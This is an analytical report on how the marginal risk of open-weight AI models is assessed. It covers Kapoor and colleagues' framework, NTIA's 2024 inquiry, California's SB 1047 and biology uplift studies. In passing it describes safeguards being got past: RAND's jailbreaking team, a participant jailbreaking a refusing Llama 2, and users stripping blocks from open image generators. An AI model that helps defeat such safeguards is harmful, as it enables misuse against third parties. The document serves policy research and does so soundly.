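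Eleven of the paper's authors had affiliations outside academia, and seven worked for organisations that build, host or promote open technology. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it as a position paper, a category for arguing a point of view. Researchers also disagreed about the substance. Five months earlier, Seger and colleagues, most of them at universities and policy institutes, had argued for withholding some future models. Stefano Maffulli, a co-author, presented the paper in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* as an answer to people who thought releasing Llama 2 was a net negative for society. "Academic consensus" is therefore a poor description of the paper, but this doesn't make its argument wrong, and some of its findings were unwelcome for open developers.

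People on different sides did later agree on the method, though not on the findings. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace brought together some of them from AI companies, universities and civil society. The resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), has 18 signatories, including Elizabeth Seger and two of the 25, Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron. They agreed that release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits. They also found no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. But they called that judgement tentative and left open how to choose a baseline.

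In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that analysts should evaluate the risks of openness in marginal terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* endorses the idea less strongly, calling marginal risk "one approach".

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst goes through six steps for each misuse vector, such as phishing.

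1. Threat identification: say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service have different methods and resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much phishing there is, and how much harm it does, without open models.
3. Existing defences: describe what already limits that harm, such as spam filters and laws, and how well it works.
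4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what open models add. If they only repeat what is on Wikipedia, or if existing filters catch AI-written emails as easily as human ones, they add little. They add more if they make a new kind of attack possible or produce more attacks than the defences can handle.
5. Ease of defending: consider how defences could change in response, including with the help of open models.
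6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models improve or how quickly criminals adopt them.

An uplift study fits in the fourth step. Under this framework, though, a large measured gain doesn't necessarily mean a high marginal risk. An analyst might accept that a model doubles the output of phishing emails and still judge the marginal risk low, because filters will stop the additional ones. A modest gain can also create a high marginal risk if it overwhelms a defence that was already at its limit.

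The framework defines marginal risk broadly, as something closer to the added harm that would remain after society had responded than to a difference in success rates. This definition is a better guide for policy, but it is much harder to measure, and the fifth step requires a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues offer no formula for combining the steps and no threshold for unacceptable risk, so the result is a verdict in words, such as "low" or "considerable".

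### Seven earlier studies, graded

To show what earlier work lacked, Kapoor and colleagues chose one study for each of seven misuse vectors and marked it on every step. Two were the 2023 papers by Gopal and colleagues and by Seger and colleagues, the second of which they marked only on cybersecurity. The other five covered AI-written phishing emails (Hazell, 2023); the cost of propaganda (Musser, 2023); machine-learning research that others might misuse, including for voice cloning (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019); services that "undress" people in photographs (Lakatos, 2023); and child sexual abuse material (Thiel and colleagues, 2023).

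| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defending | Uncertainty and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell: phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Seger and colleagues: cybersecurity | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Musser: disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Gopal and colleagues: biosecurity | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
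| Ovadya and Whittlestone: voice cloning | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Lakatos: intimate images | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Thiel and colleagues: child abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all described the threat clearly, but four received no credit for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a low mark does not mean a study is flawed. Several of the researchers had set out to answer other questions, and a study did not have to compare open models with anything to be selected. The Ovadya and Whittlestone paper is from 2019, before today's open language models existed.

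The marks are also stricter than they look, because "none" in the marginal-risk column doesn't always mean that the researchers made no comparison. Musser compared the cost of evading a closed model's monitoring with the cost of using an open model. Kapoor and colleagues counted this under ease of defending and gave no credit for marginal risk, because Musser had not shown that cheaper propaganda persuades anyone or that producing text is a large part of the cost of a campaign. Gopal and colleagues had compared a model that refuses with an uncensored copy, which is a rough version of the closed baseline. They also got "none", because they had made no comparison with the internet and had not analysed how easily people could jailbreak or fine-tune a closed model. The last criticism is a little harsh, since they had reported that one participant jailbroke the refusing version, and "partial"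 would have been a fair mark.

Thiel and colleagues met the standard at every step, and their conclusion was unfavourable to open models. They found that less than 1% of the material on forums that share child abuse material was photorealistic and computer-generated, which gave them a low baseline. Most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with its watermarking switched off. The added harms included new images of children who had already been abused, and more work for the moderators and police who must find the real victims among the fakes. Thiel and colleagues also examined the possible defences and their weaknesses. Their study shows that researchers in 2023 could meet the standard, at least where the misuse was already happening and they could count it. Researchers who warn about a pandemic that nobody has yet caused cannot collect evidence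 of that kind.

### Automated discovery of software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues then used the framework in two analyses of their own, which they call preliminary. The first concerns software that searches other software for security flaws. Individual hackers, small groups and states could all use an open model to find such flaws.

The existing risk was substantial. Defenders have to worry about every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers had automated tools long before language models. "Fuzzing" programs feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security, helps automate the search. Defenders use the same tools on their own systems, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.

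The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models to automate the discovery of software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. Keeping a model closed would not necessarily have prevented such use. To illustrate this, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of code, which contained a flaw that its maintainers had recently disclosed. Both models found the flaw, a failure to check that the data would fit in the memory set aside for it. A developer who wants to fix code asks the same question as an attacker who wants to exploit it, so a company monitoring its API cannot easily tell them apart.

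The defenders' prospects looked good, since Google had used language models to make its fuzzing of open-source software cover more code and to help explain malware to analysts. The paper concluded that the current marginal risk was low.

They based that conclusion on three stated assumptions: that defenders "will continue to have better access" to the best tools for finding flaws, that they will invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The first can hold even though publishing weights gives both sides the same model on the same day. Defenders can inspect their own systems from the inside, may have more money, and may get early access to a stronger closed model, though this last advantage shrinks as open models catch up with closed ones. The first assumption also covers only finding flaws. A defender who finds one must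 still write a fix and get everyone to install it, and an attacker can use the flaw in the meantime.

There was little evidence on the attackers' side. One code sample can show that a closed model will answer such a question, but not that open and closed models are equally good at finding flaws. The absence of known successes was some evidence about the models of early 2024, but very little about later ones. The paper limited its conclusion to the time of writing and noted that other cyber risks, such as writing malware, need separate analysis.

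### Faked intimate images

The second analysis concerns sexual images made by altering pictures of a real person without consent. The makers are mostly individuals and online groups, and their targets include acquaintances and public figures.

People had committed this abuse for years before open image generators, using Photoshop and later face-swapping programs. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had used simpler techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media companies could remove such images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms, but the software was already widespread and ran on ordinary computers.

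Even against that background, the authors judged the marginal risk of open models "considerable" and plausible defences hard to find. A user can fine-tune an open image generator on pictures of one person and then produce new sexual images of them, a harm with documented victims. Once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can use it more easily than they could ever use Photoshop. The developer of a closed image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily remove the block.

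The framework supported openness in the case of cyberattacks but counted against it in the case of fake sexual images. Finding software flaws helps defenders at least as much as attackers, but generating more fake images does not protect victims. The developer of a closed model can also recognise a request for a sexual image of a named person more easily than a malicious question about code.

Although the authors found a considerable marginal risk, they did not recommend withholding models. They thought it generally infeasible to stop image generators from spreading, because many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They favoured action against the distribution of models tailored for this abuse and against the images themselves. Several legislatures were considering penalties, but the authors doubted how well these would work on anonymous or encrypted channels. People would also go on misusing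 existing models even if every future model had robust safeguards.

### Limits that the authors concede

Kapoor and colleagues write that their six steps are "not a complete framework for making release decisions". The steps include no way to weigh the added risk of releasing a model against the added benefits, or to account for what society loses when a developer keeps a useful model closed. Two people could therefore agree on all six steps and still disagree about whether to release a model.

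The framework also covers only known risks. An analyst has to name a threat before assessing it, so any misuse that nobody has thought of is left out of the analysis. The authors separately set aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control, which they call speculative, and restrict marginal risk to intentional misuse. Some defences also depend on several organisations cooperating. To reduce fake intimate images, for example, a model developer, a social media company and a site that hosts fine-tuned models would all have to work together. An analyst can use the framework to identify that need, but the authors do not claim that it brings about the cooperation.

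### Choosing the baseline

A more serious objection is that the choice of baseline can determine the answer before anyone looks at evidence. The paper's own example shows how. A new open image generator adds considerable risk compared with Photoshop or a closed generator that blocks sexual requests, but little compared with the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already have, if its quality is similar, even though the victims and images are the same.

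The definition allows the baseline to shift as new models are released. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". In February 2024 the obvious existing technologies were search engines and photo editors, but each model released later also becomes an existing technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines: a "pre-AI" baseline without modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

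Even supporters of marginal risk saw early on that the baseline was hard to define. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally recommends marginal over total risk where AI worsens an existing danger, citing Kapoor and colleagues, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether a company may count its own or only its competitors'. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects making an open release depend on a comparison with the previous open release, which it warns would be "a slippery slope".

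The blog post *marginal risk is bs*, which is about AI developers in general, makes a moral version of the objection. It uses the example of a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. The analogy is effective against a developer who treats other people's recklessness as permission, but less effective against a regulator, who has to know how much harm a restriction would prevent and for whom the second laboratory therefore matters.

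Kapoor and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They wrote that analysts could choose baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model through an API. In the framework's sixth step, analysts must also state their assumptions, which should include the baseline. This is a fair reply to the charge that the framework has a built-in answer. Others can then dispute the choice of baseline, but the framework gives no rule for making it, so someone who wants a low figure can still pick a baseline that produces one.

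### Who has to prove what

The other dispute is about what to do when evidence is missing. In March 2024, 21 people, 16 of whom had co-written the paper, answered NTIA's request for comments. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, published their submission. They argued that anyone who claims open models pose unique or unprecedented risks "must show how open models differ" from search engines, Wikipedia, closed models and other sources of danger. They wanted any substantive requirements on developers to rest on "substantial empirical evidence".

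"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" arguably applied this standard unevenly. It called the evidence on biological risk insufficient when studies lacked a comparison with the internet, but it called the marginal risk of attackers using open models to discover software flaws low after finding no evidence that they had done so. The paper had other grounds for that second verdict, chiefly the older tools and the benefits to defenders, but "unknown" would have been more consistent with its treatment of biology.

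In their brief, Bommasani and colleagues also examined the benefits of open models less strictly than the risks. They stated that open models "provide significant benefits" and found the weakness of the evidence for misuse "striking". Some of their support for the benefits was indirect. They cited a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software had added €65 billion to €95 billion to the economy, though they acknowledged that open models are not the same thing as open-source software. Kapoor and colleagues are more even-handed in the later paper, describing the size of the economic benefits as "largely undocumented" and asking competition regulators to measure it.

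Critics' best reason for putting the burden of proof on developers is that weights cannot be withdrawn after release, even if evidence of harm emerges later. In the AI Snake Oil post, the group responded by recommending investment in early-warning indicators and, in the absence of evidence, caution about measures that would deprive society of the benefits of open models without making the models less harmful. Such measures included liability for whatever users do with a model, which the group thought would amount to a ban.

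The benefits of open release are a reasonable argument against a ban but a weak one against a request for testing before release, which only delays those benefits. Bateman and colleagues settled on roughly this distinction in July 2024. They accepted open release as a lasting feature of AI, but thought that the most advanced models should in many cases face "precautionary friction", such as staged release, while developers and others learn more about the marginal risks and benefits. Developers of those models would have to produce some evidence first.

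Researchers have been slow to make the missing comparisons. In 2026, Casper and colleagues, citing the 2024 paper, still found it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues credit the marginal approach with helping to resolve the debate, but write that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines. Until they do, the same studies will usually lead a government to permit a release if it requires proof of added risk, and to delay it if it requires proof of safety.

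## The US government inquiry and report of 2024

On 21 February 2024, NTIA opened the inquiry that Executive Order 14110 had required and gave the public until 27 March to comment. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, said in the announcement that open-weight models could spread innovation by making powerful tools accessible, but that the "same accessibility also poses serious risks".

### The questions and the people who answered

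NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), already contained two of the three usual baselines. NTIA asked how the security risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and with those of "other types of software systems and information resources". It did not use the phrase "marginal risk" in its questions or ask for a comparison with open models already in circulation. It did ask how long open models took to match closed ones, and this lag later became central to its recommendations.

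NTIA (2024) had received more than 300 comments by 5 April. Its report gives the total as 332, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362.

Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, called the exchange "dysfunctional". NTIA had asked about 52 questions, and most commenters focused on one or two. Many replied anonymously. Most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome, and very few consumers took part. Aaronson contrasted the comments, which mostly seemed to favour open models, with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know.

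Aaronson also writes, incorrectly, that NTIA left all details of the public response out of its final report. The endnotes quote dozens of comments, some at length. Aaronson could fairly have criticized NTIA for describing commenters' views on marginal risk without counting how many held each one.

### Footnote 30

NTIA published the inquiry's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. The agency wrote that commenters "generally agreed" that an analysis of marginal risks and benefits was appropriate, and footnote 30 supports this with quotations from 17 comments. Several came from businesses and their associations, including Meta, Microsoft, GitHub (which Microsoft owns), the software company Databricks and the US Chamber of Commerce. Others came from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and from civil-society groups such as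 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute. The footnote also quotes the researchers who had developed the framework, whose comment Stanford HAI published.

The commenters shared the term "marginal risk" but took different positions. Meta wanted NTIA to compare open models with earlier technologies and with closed models. CDT added to the comparison smaller models that carry similar risks and would be much harder to contain. GitHub had already concluded that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". Databricks went further and wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". A commenter could therefore ask for the test either to find out whether open models were dangerous or because they were already confident of the answer.

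The footnote cites seventeen comments, about 5% of the 332. It begins "See, e.g.," so NTIA was giving examples rather than a full count, but all of them agree with the sentence they are cited for. Two notes later, on how far open models lag behind closed ones, NTIA lists dissenting comments after "But see". It lists none on marginal risk, though some commenters had proposed a different test.

The last comment in the footnote gives NTIA less support than it appears to. NTIA quotes a line from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) on the importance of considering what open models add to earlier technologies. The Center went on to say that small studies had found no statistically significant advantage over search engines in planning biological attacks, and that planning an attack is far from carrying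 one out. But it opened the next paragraph by warning that these caveats "may provide cold comfort in the time ahead".

The Center wanted the government to plan for a future in which open models might give meaningful help to people making biological weapons, and to consider whether narrow export controls might then be justified. It gave three reasons. First, models were improving quickly, and in one OpenAI study experts with GPT-4 had scored higher than those without it on all five measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. Second, no study had tested models deliberately trained on virology literature, or language models working together with specialised biological software. Third, a lack of laboratory skill was becoming less of an obstacle, because researchers could pay to use automated equipment remotely.

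It illustrated the problem with Evo, an open model that designs DNA, RNA and proteins. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, from its training data. Less than a month after release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The case shows how easily outsiders can undo a developer's precaution, though it doesn't show that anyone had made Evo dangerous, since gene therapists use these viruses to deliver treatments. NTIA quotes the Evo example in another note, but footnote 30 alone does not show how far the Center's advice differed from GitHub's.

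### Comments that wanted limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley group that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, proposed that developers should release weights only when they can be "confident that this will not cause significant harm", which makes uncertainty a reason to withhold them. MIRI thought that the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that the value of outside research was a reason to make them more open, but it wanted to set a precedent for later models. It argued that nobody could reliably predict what a model would be able to do, or rule out an ability after training, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model than its developer did.

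MIRI's rule is partly comparative. To gain confidence that weights are safe, MIRI suggested having evaluators try to get help from the model with dangerous tasks, using every available enhancement. If the model did not "meaningfully assist" them, meaning help them do better than they would have done alone, it might be safe to release. MIRI also named a baseline when it suggested that AI could be more useful to attackers than a search engine, because it tailors explanations to the person asking and combines information from several sources. Its disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues was over what to do when nobody has measured how much help a model adds.

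The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended both better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive and measures to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

OpenAI (2024) gave the inquiry its most concrete example of what a closed model allows, though it did not ask for a ban. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, since the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. OpenAI had an interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models. The argument is sound, but it shows only that OpenAI could interrupt the hackers, not how much this delayed them or whether they moved to other tools.

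OpenAI also told NTIA that anyone assessing an open release should test modified versions, including fine-tuned ones, as a malicious user might. It thought developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risks before any release, open or closed. It wrote of such risks that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent". NTIA reached a very similar conclusion four months later.

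Some of the scientists who had warned about biological risks in 2023 sent proposals to a different agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was holding its own consultation under the executive order. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, who had co-written the paper on the experiment with an uncensored Llama 2, asked for comprehensive risk assessments, rigorous tests before deployment and "Know-Your-Customer" checks, in which a company verifies who its users are.

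Their experiment did reach NTIA through a comment from Johns Hopkins, which used it to show how cheaply outsiders could remove safeguards. A footnote in the comment noted that the experiment lacked a comparison with the internet. NTIA cited the September 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues when discussing the weakness of safeguards in open models and jailbreaks that carry over to closed ones, but it did not adopt the paper's view that some future models may be too dangerous to release.

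### Three conditions for a marginal risk

The general definition in NTIA's report compares open weights with closed models and with other technologies. NTIA then sets out three conditions that a risk or benefit must meet to count as marginal:

1. It is greater with widely available weights than with a closed model of the same class.
2. It is greater than with technologies that aren't AI, such as search engines, and greater than with AI models too small to be "dual-use foundation models". NTIA puts the dividing line at 10 billion parameters.
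3. It comes from models whose weights developers have yet to release, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

Phishing shows how the conditions work together. NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might give attackers the most additional help with phishing and similar deception. Suppose a developer is about to publish a new 70-billion-parameter model, and a criminal group plans to use it to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords.

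The new model is more useful to the group than a closed one because nobody can close the group's account. The text may be no better, since a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks innocent and a closed model will usually write it too. The risk meets the closed-model condition mainly because the group can send more emails and carry on after someone notices.

The comparison with other technology is a harder test to pass. Criminals already have templates, human writers and small AI models. NTIA notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes an invoice email as convincing as a larger model's, the larger model's risk isn't marginal under NTIA's rule, even though both are open-weight models and the employee loses the same password either way.

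The group can also use Llama 2 or Mixtral, which are already available to download. The new model adds something only if it does a task better than these older models, such as keeping up a conversation with a suspicious employee or writing fluently in a language they handle badly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 recipients give up their passwords when the group uses the new model. The figure is 8 with templates, 14 with a closed model whose developer bans accounts, and 19 with an older open model. The new model's margin is 12 over templates and 6 over the closed model, but only 1 over the older open model, which the group can already download. Because a risk has to meet all the conditions, only the smallest margin, 1 in 1,000, counts.

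NTIA qualified this by writing that the comparison with released models is "most relevant" to policies that restrict weights. The qualification is sensible because withholding the new model would spare one employee in 1,000, whereas better email filters might protect many of the 20, whichever model wrote the messages. Comparing new models with released ones also lets the baseline shift with each release, an objection that critics pressed harder in 2025.

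Read literally, the size limit also excludes the clearest case of added harm from open weights in the analysis by Kapoor and colleagues, which was fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. NTIA notes that people make these with models well below 10 billion parameters; the largest version of Stable Diffusion has about 3 billion. That reading places such models in the baseline, so their misuse doesn't count as a marginal risk of open weights. NTIA discussed the images anyway and quoted Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, which described the misuse as "a harm occurring today". NTIA acknowledged the limit on its scope, which came from the executive order, and advised the government to consider many features of a model besides its size.

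### Findings on biological and cyber risks

On biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA said that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift on these tasks relative to open source information resources on the Internet". This is hard to reconcile with its statement on the same page that it "remains unclear" how the weapons-related information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines.

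The evidence supports the second statement better. The endnote to the flat denial cites no study that supports it and gives a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure model AlphaFold. Elsewhere on the page, NTIA cites a RAND experiment, one of the small studies that had found no statistically significant difference, but that finding does not prove that there is no difference.

NTIA was more cautious about future models, which it thought could pose risks if their developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data, or if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. It singled out biological design tools like Evo because they can create new information, while language models mostly pass on what is already available. Like critics of the 2023 warnings, it stressed that information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon. It wanted later studies to assess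 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately.

NTIA found the marginal risk of cyberattacks "unclear" and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It was more cautious than Kapoor and colleagues, who had rated the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws "low", but it repeated several of their points, including that hackers may not bother to change methods that work. NTIA also said that a greater number of attacks could overwhelm law enforcement.

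The report's evidence included an attack that had already happened. The main text says that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login details, while an endnote says more definitely that the model "has already helped" them design the tools. Both cite press coverage of the same findings by the security company CrowdStrike. Even if the endnote is right, the case shows only that criminals had used an open model, not that they needed one.

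### The conclusion and two neglected passages

NTIA found the evidence on marginal risks and benefits insufficient to "definitively conclude" either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". It recommended that the government not restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models "at this time".

Only the first half of that conclusion could have been different, because no evidence available in 2024 could have shown that restrictions would never be appropriate. NTIA's findings on biology and cyberattacks also imply that the evidence did not show open release to be safe for the time being. NTIA nevertheless let releases continue while the government learned more. It argued that a ban would reduce what researchers could learn, that other countries might publish similar weights anyway, and that restrictions would burden developers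 so heavily that they "should require significant evidence of risk". This put the burden of proof on those who wanted limits, which was close to what Kapoor and colleagues had wanted and the opposite of what MIRI had proposed.

Many summaries simplified the report. NTIA headlined its own press release with its support for open models to promote innovation. The Associated Press reported that the White House saw no need to restrict open-source AI, at least for now. A commentary in Tech Policy Press praised NTIA's "nuanced" call for monitoring "rather than resorting to restrictions". These are fair accounts of the immediate recommendation, but they include less of the uncertainty behind it, which makes two passages in the report easy to miss.

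NTIA adopted the marginal test to avoid rules for open models that were "unduly stricter" than the rules for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that this "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist, and that the government should manage the risks of both open models and the alternatives. A low marginal risk is therefore a reason not to regulate open models more strictly, but it doesn't show that a model is safe.

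The other is about timing. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and NTIA admitted that such work reveals relatively little about the next release. It warned that unless research and monitoring improved, any evidence that would justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". That is too late for an open model. Because NTIA also recommended not restricting anything yet, its policy could fail to catch a model whose risks justify restrictions, which it was meant to do.

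### The policymaking runway

NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. If closed models usually gain a dangerous ability first, the government can detect it in them and act before open models have it. NTIA called the time between the two the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it continuously. The method works only if that time is long enough to write and enforce a rule, and it fails if an open model gains the ability first.

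Commenters disagreed about how long the runway was:

| Commenter | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Unlearn.AI | 6 months to 1 year |
| Stability AI | 8 to 10 months in recent cases, down from about 28 |
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years |
| MIRI | About 2 years |
| Meta | No general estimate possible |

MIRI based its figure on a single pair of models, GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, and called the inference naive. Respondents also disagreed about whether the gap was narrowing. Stability AI and Databricks thought it was or might be, while Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued for the Center for a New American Security that rising costs and secrecy could widen it. Later measurements of the lag matter because the government has yet to decide what would make it act, and a lag of six months would give it much less time to do so than a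 lag of two years.

The rest of the plan had three stages. The government would collect evidence through research and through audits that it might make compulsory. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold, the government could restrict access to weights or take other measures, such as controlling physical materials or improving email filters. Despite its opposition to restrictions, NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became public.

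An appendix gives an example of how thresholds could work for weapons. Evaluators would ask how much training someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and how tightly suppliers control the materials. If only people with doctorates could do it, using heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If an average person could do it with the same materials, the example suggests restricting both open weights and access to closed models.

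NTIA presented the grid as an illustration, not a proposal. Its thresholds are mostly absolute. They depend on who can make a weapon with the model, and experts compare the model with other resources only when judging how much additional help it gave. This is reasonable for a government preparing for an attack, but it is a different test from the three conditions earlier in the report.

NTIA conceded that the government was not yet equipped to monitor or address many of these risks, but parts of the plan went ahead. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that NTIA had expected to test leading models, and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models were closed, so these were the kind of early tests NTIA had in mind.

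On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for NTIA's inquiry. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In September 2025 it published a comparison of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models, most of them closed, and found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind. The comparison measured the gap between open and closed models, though its main subject was competition with China. None of these evaluations came with thresholds that committed the government to a response, which NTIA's plan had included to turn evidence into action.

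### California's exclusion for public information

While NTIA was writing its report, California's legislature was debating a bill that would have put a baseline into law. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have applied to open and closed models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power.

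When Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, it covered abilities that could enable such harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to a covered model. The version that the legislature passed in late August was more specific and excluded harms that resulted from information in the model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources. This exclusion resembles NTIA's comparison with search engines and addresses the complaint that the 2023 warnings ignored what was already on the internet.

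Unlike NTIA's test, the bill did not accept a covered model, or a modified version of one, as the public source. A developer could point to a textbook, a website or a small AI model, but not to a rival's large open model that gave the same answer. Large models already in circulation therefore could not lower the standard for the next one, as they could under NTIA's third condition.

The exclusion also applied only to information, so it would not have excused a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack itself. It did not settle the dispute between Gopal and colleagues and their critics over a model that only finds, combines and explains public material for a beginner. A court would have had to decide whether an ordinary person could reasonably have obtained that explanation elsewhere.

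Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so it never came before a court. His objection, which did not concern public information, was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

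## Biology experiments that compared AI with internet search, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, RAND published the controlled study it had been running in 2023. Other researchers followed with experiments of the same design, in which one group had access to an AI model and the internet and the other had only the internet. Some experiments asked participants to answer questions or write plans, while others had them do laboratory work. AI helped far more with the questions and plans than with the laboratory work.

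### RAND's twelve teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning an attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot identified as "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models, so the participants were not beginners. They had seven weeks and could each work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

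Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an attacker to act on.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of existing models. The low scores support this conclusion for the teams in the study and its two chatbots, which dated from summer 2023, but they are weaker evidence about how chatbots compare with internet search. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Only four teams used the internet alone, so one unusual team could also shift their average. The lowest-scoring of the four spent the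 first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

Refusals held back some of the teams with AI. LLM A declined so many detailed questions that its users fell back on Google. RAND then added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. However, fewer experts judged that plan, and it was left out of the final discussion, where the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team also seemed to owe its biology score to diligent reading of scientific papers. Two more teams had chatbots but little experience with biology or language models, and they came last and third from last. RAND had no equally inexperienced team without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots helped them.

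In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected to RAND's broader statement that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by non-state groups. The experiment had tested planning with two chatbots that RAND did not name, so other researchers could not relate the result to any particular model.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

Later that month OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks for up to five hours, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers out of 10.

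The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the other students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of the differences was statistically significant under the test that OpenAI chose, and the company summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". But OpenAI wrote that its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects. The study could have missed a moderate effect, so "at most" was too strong.

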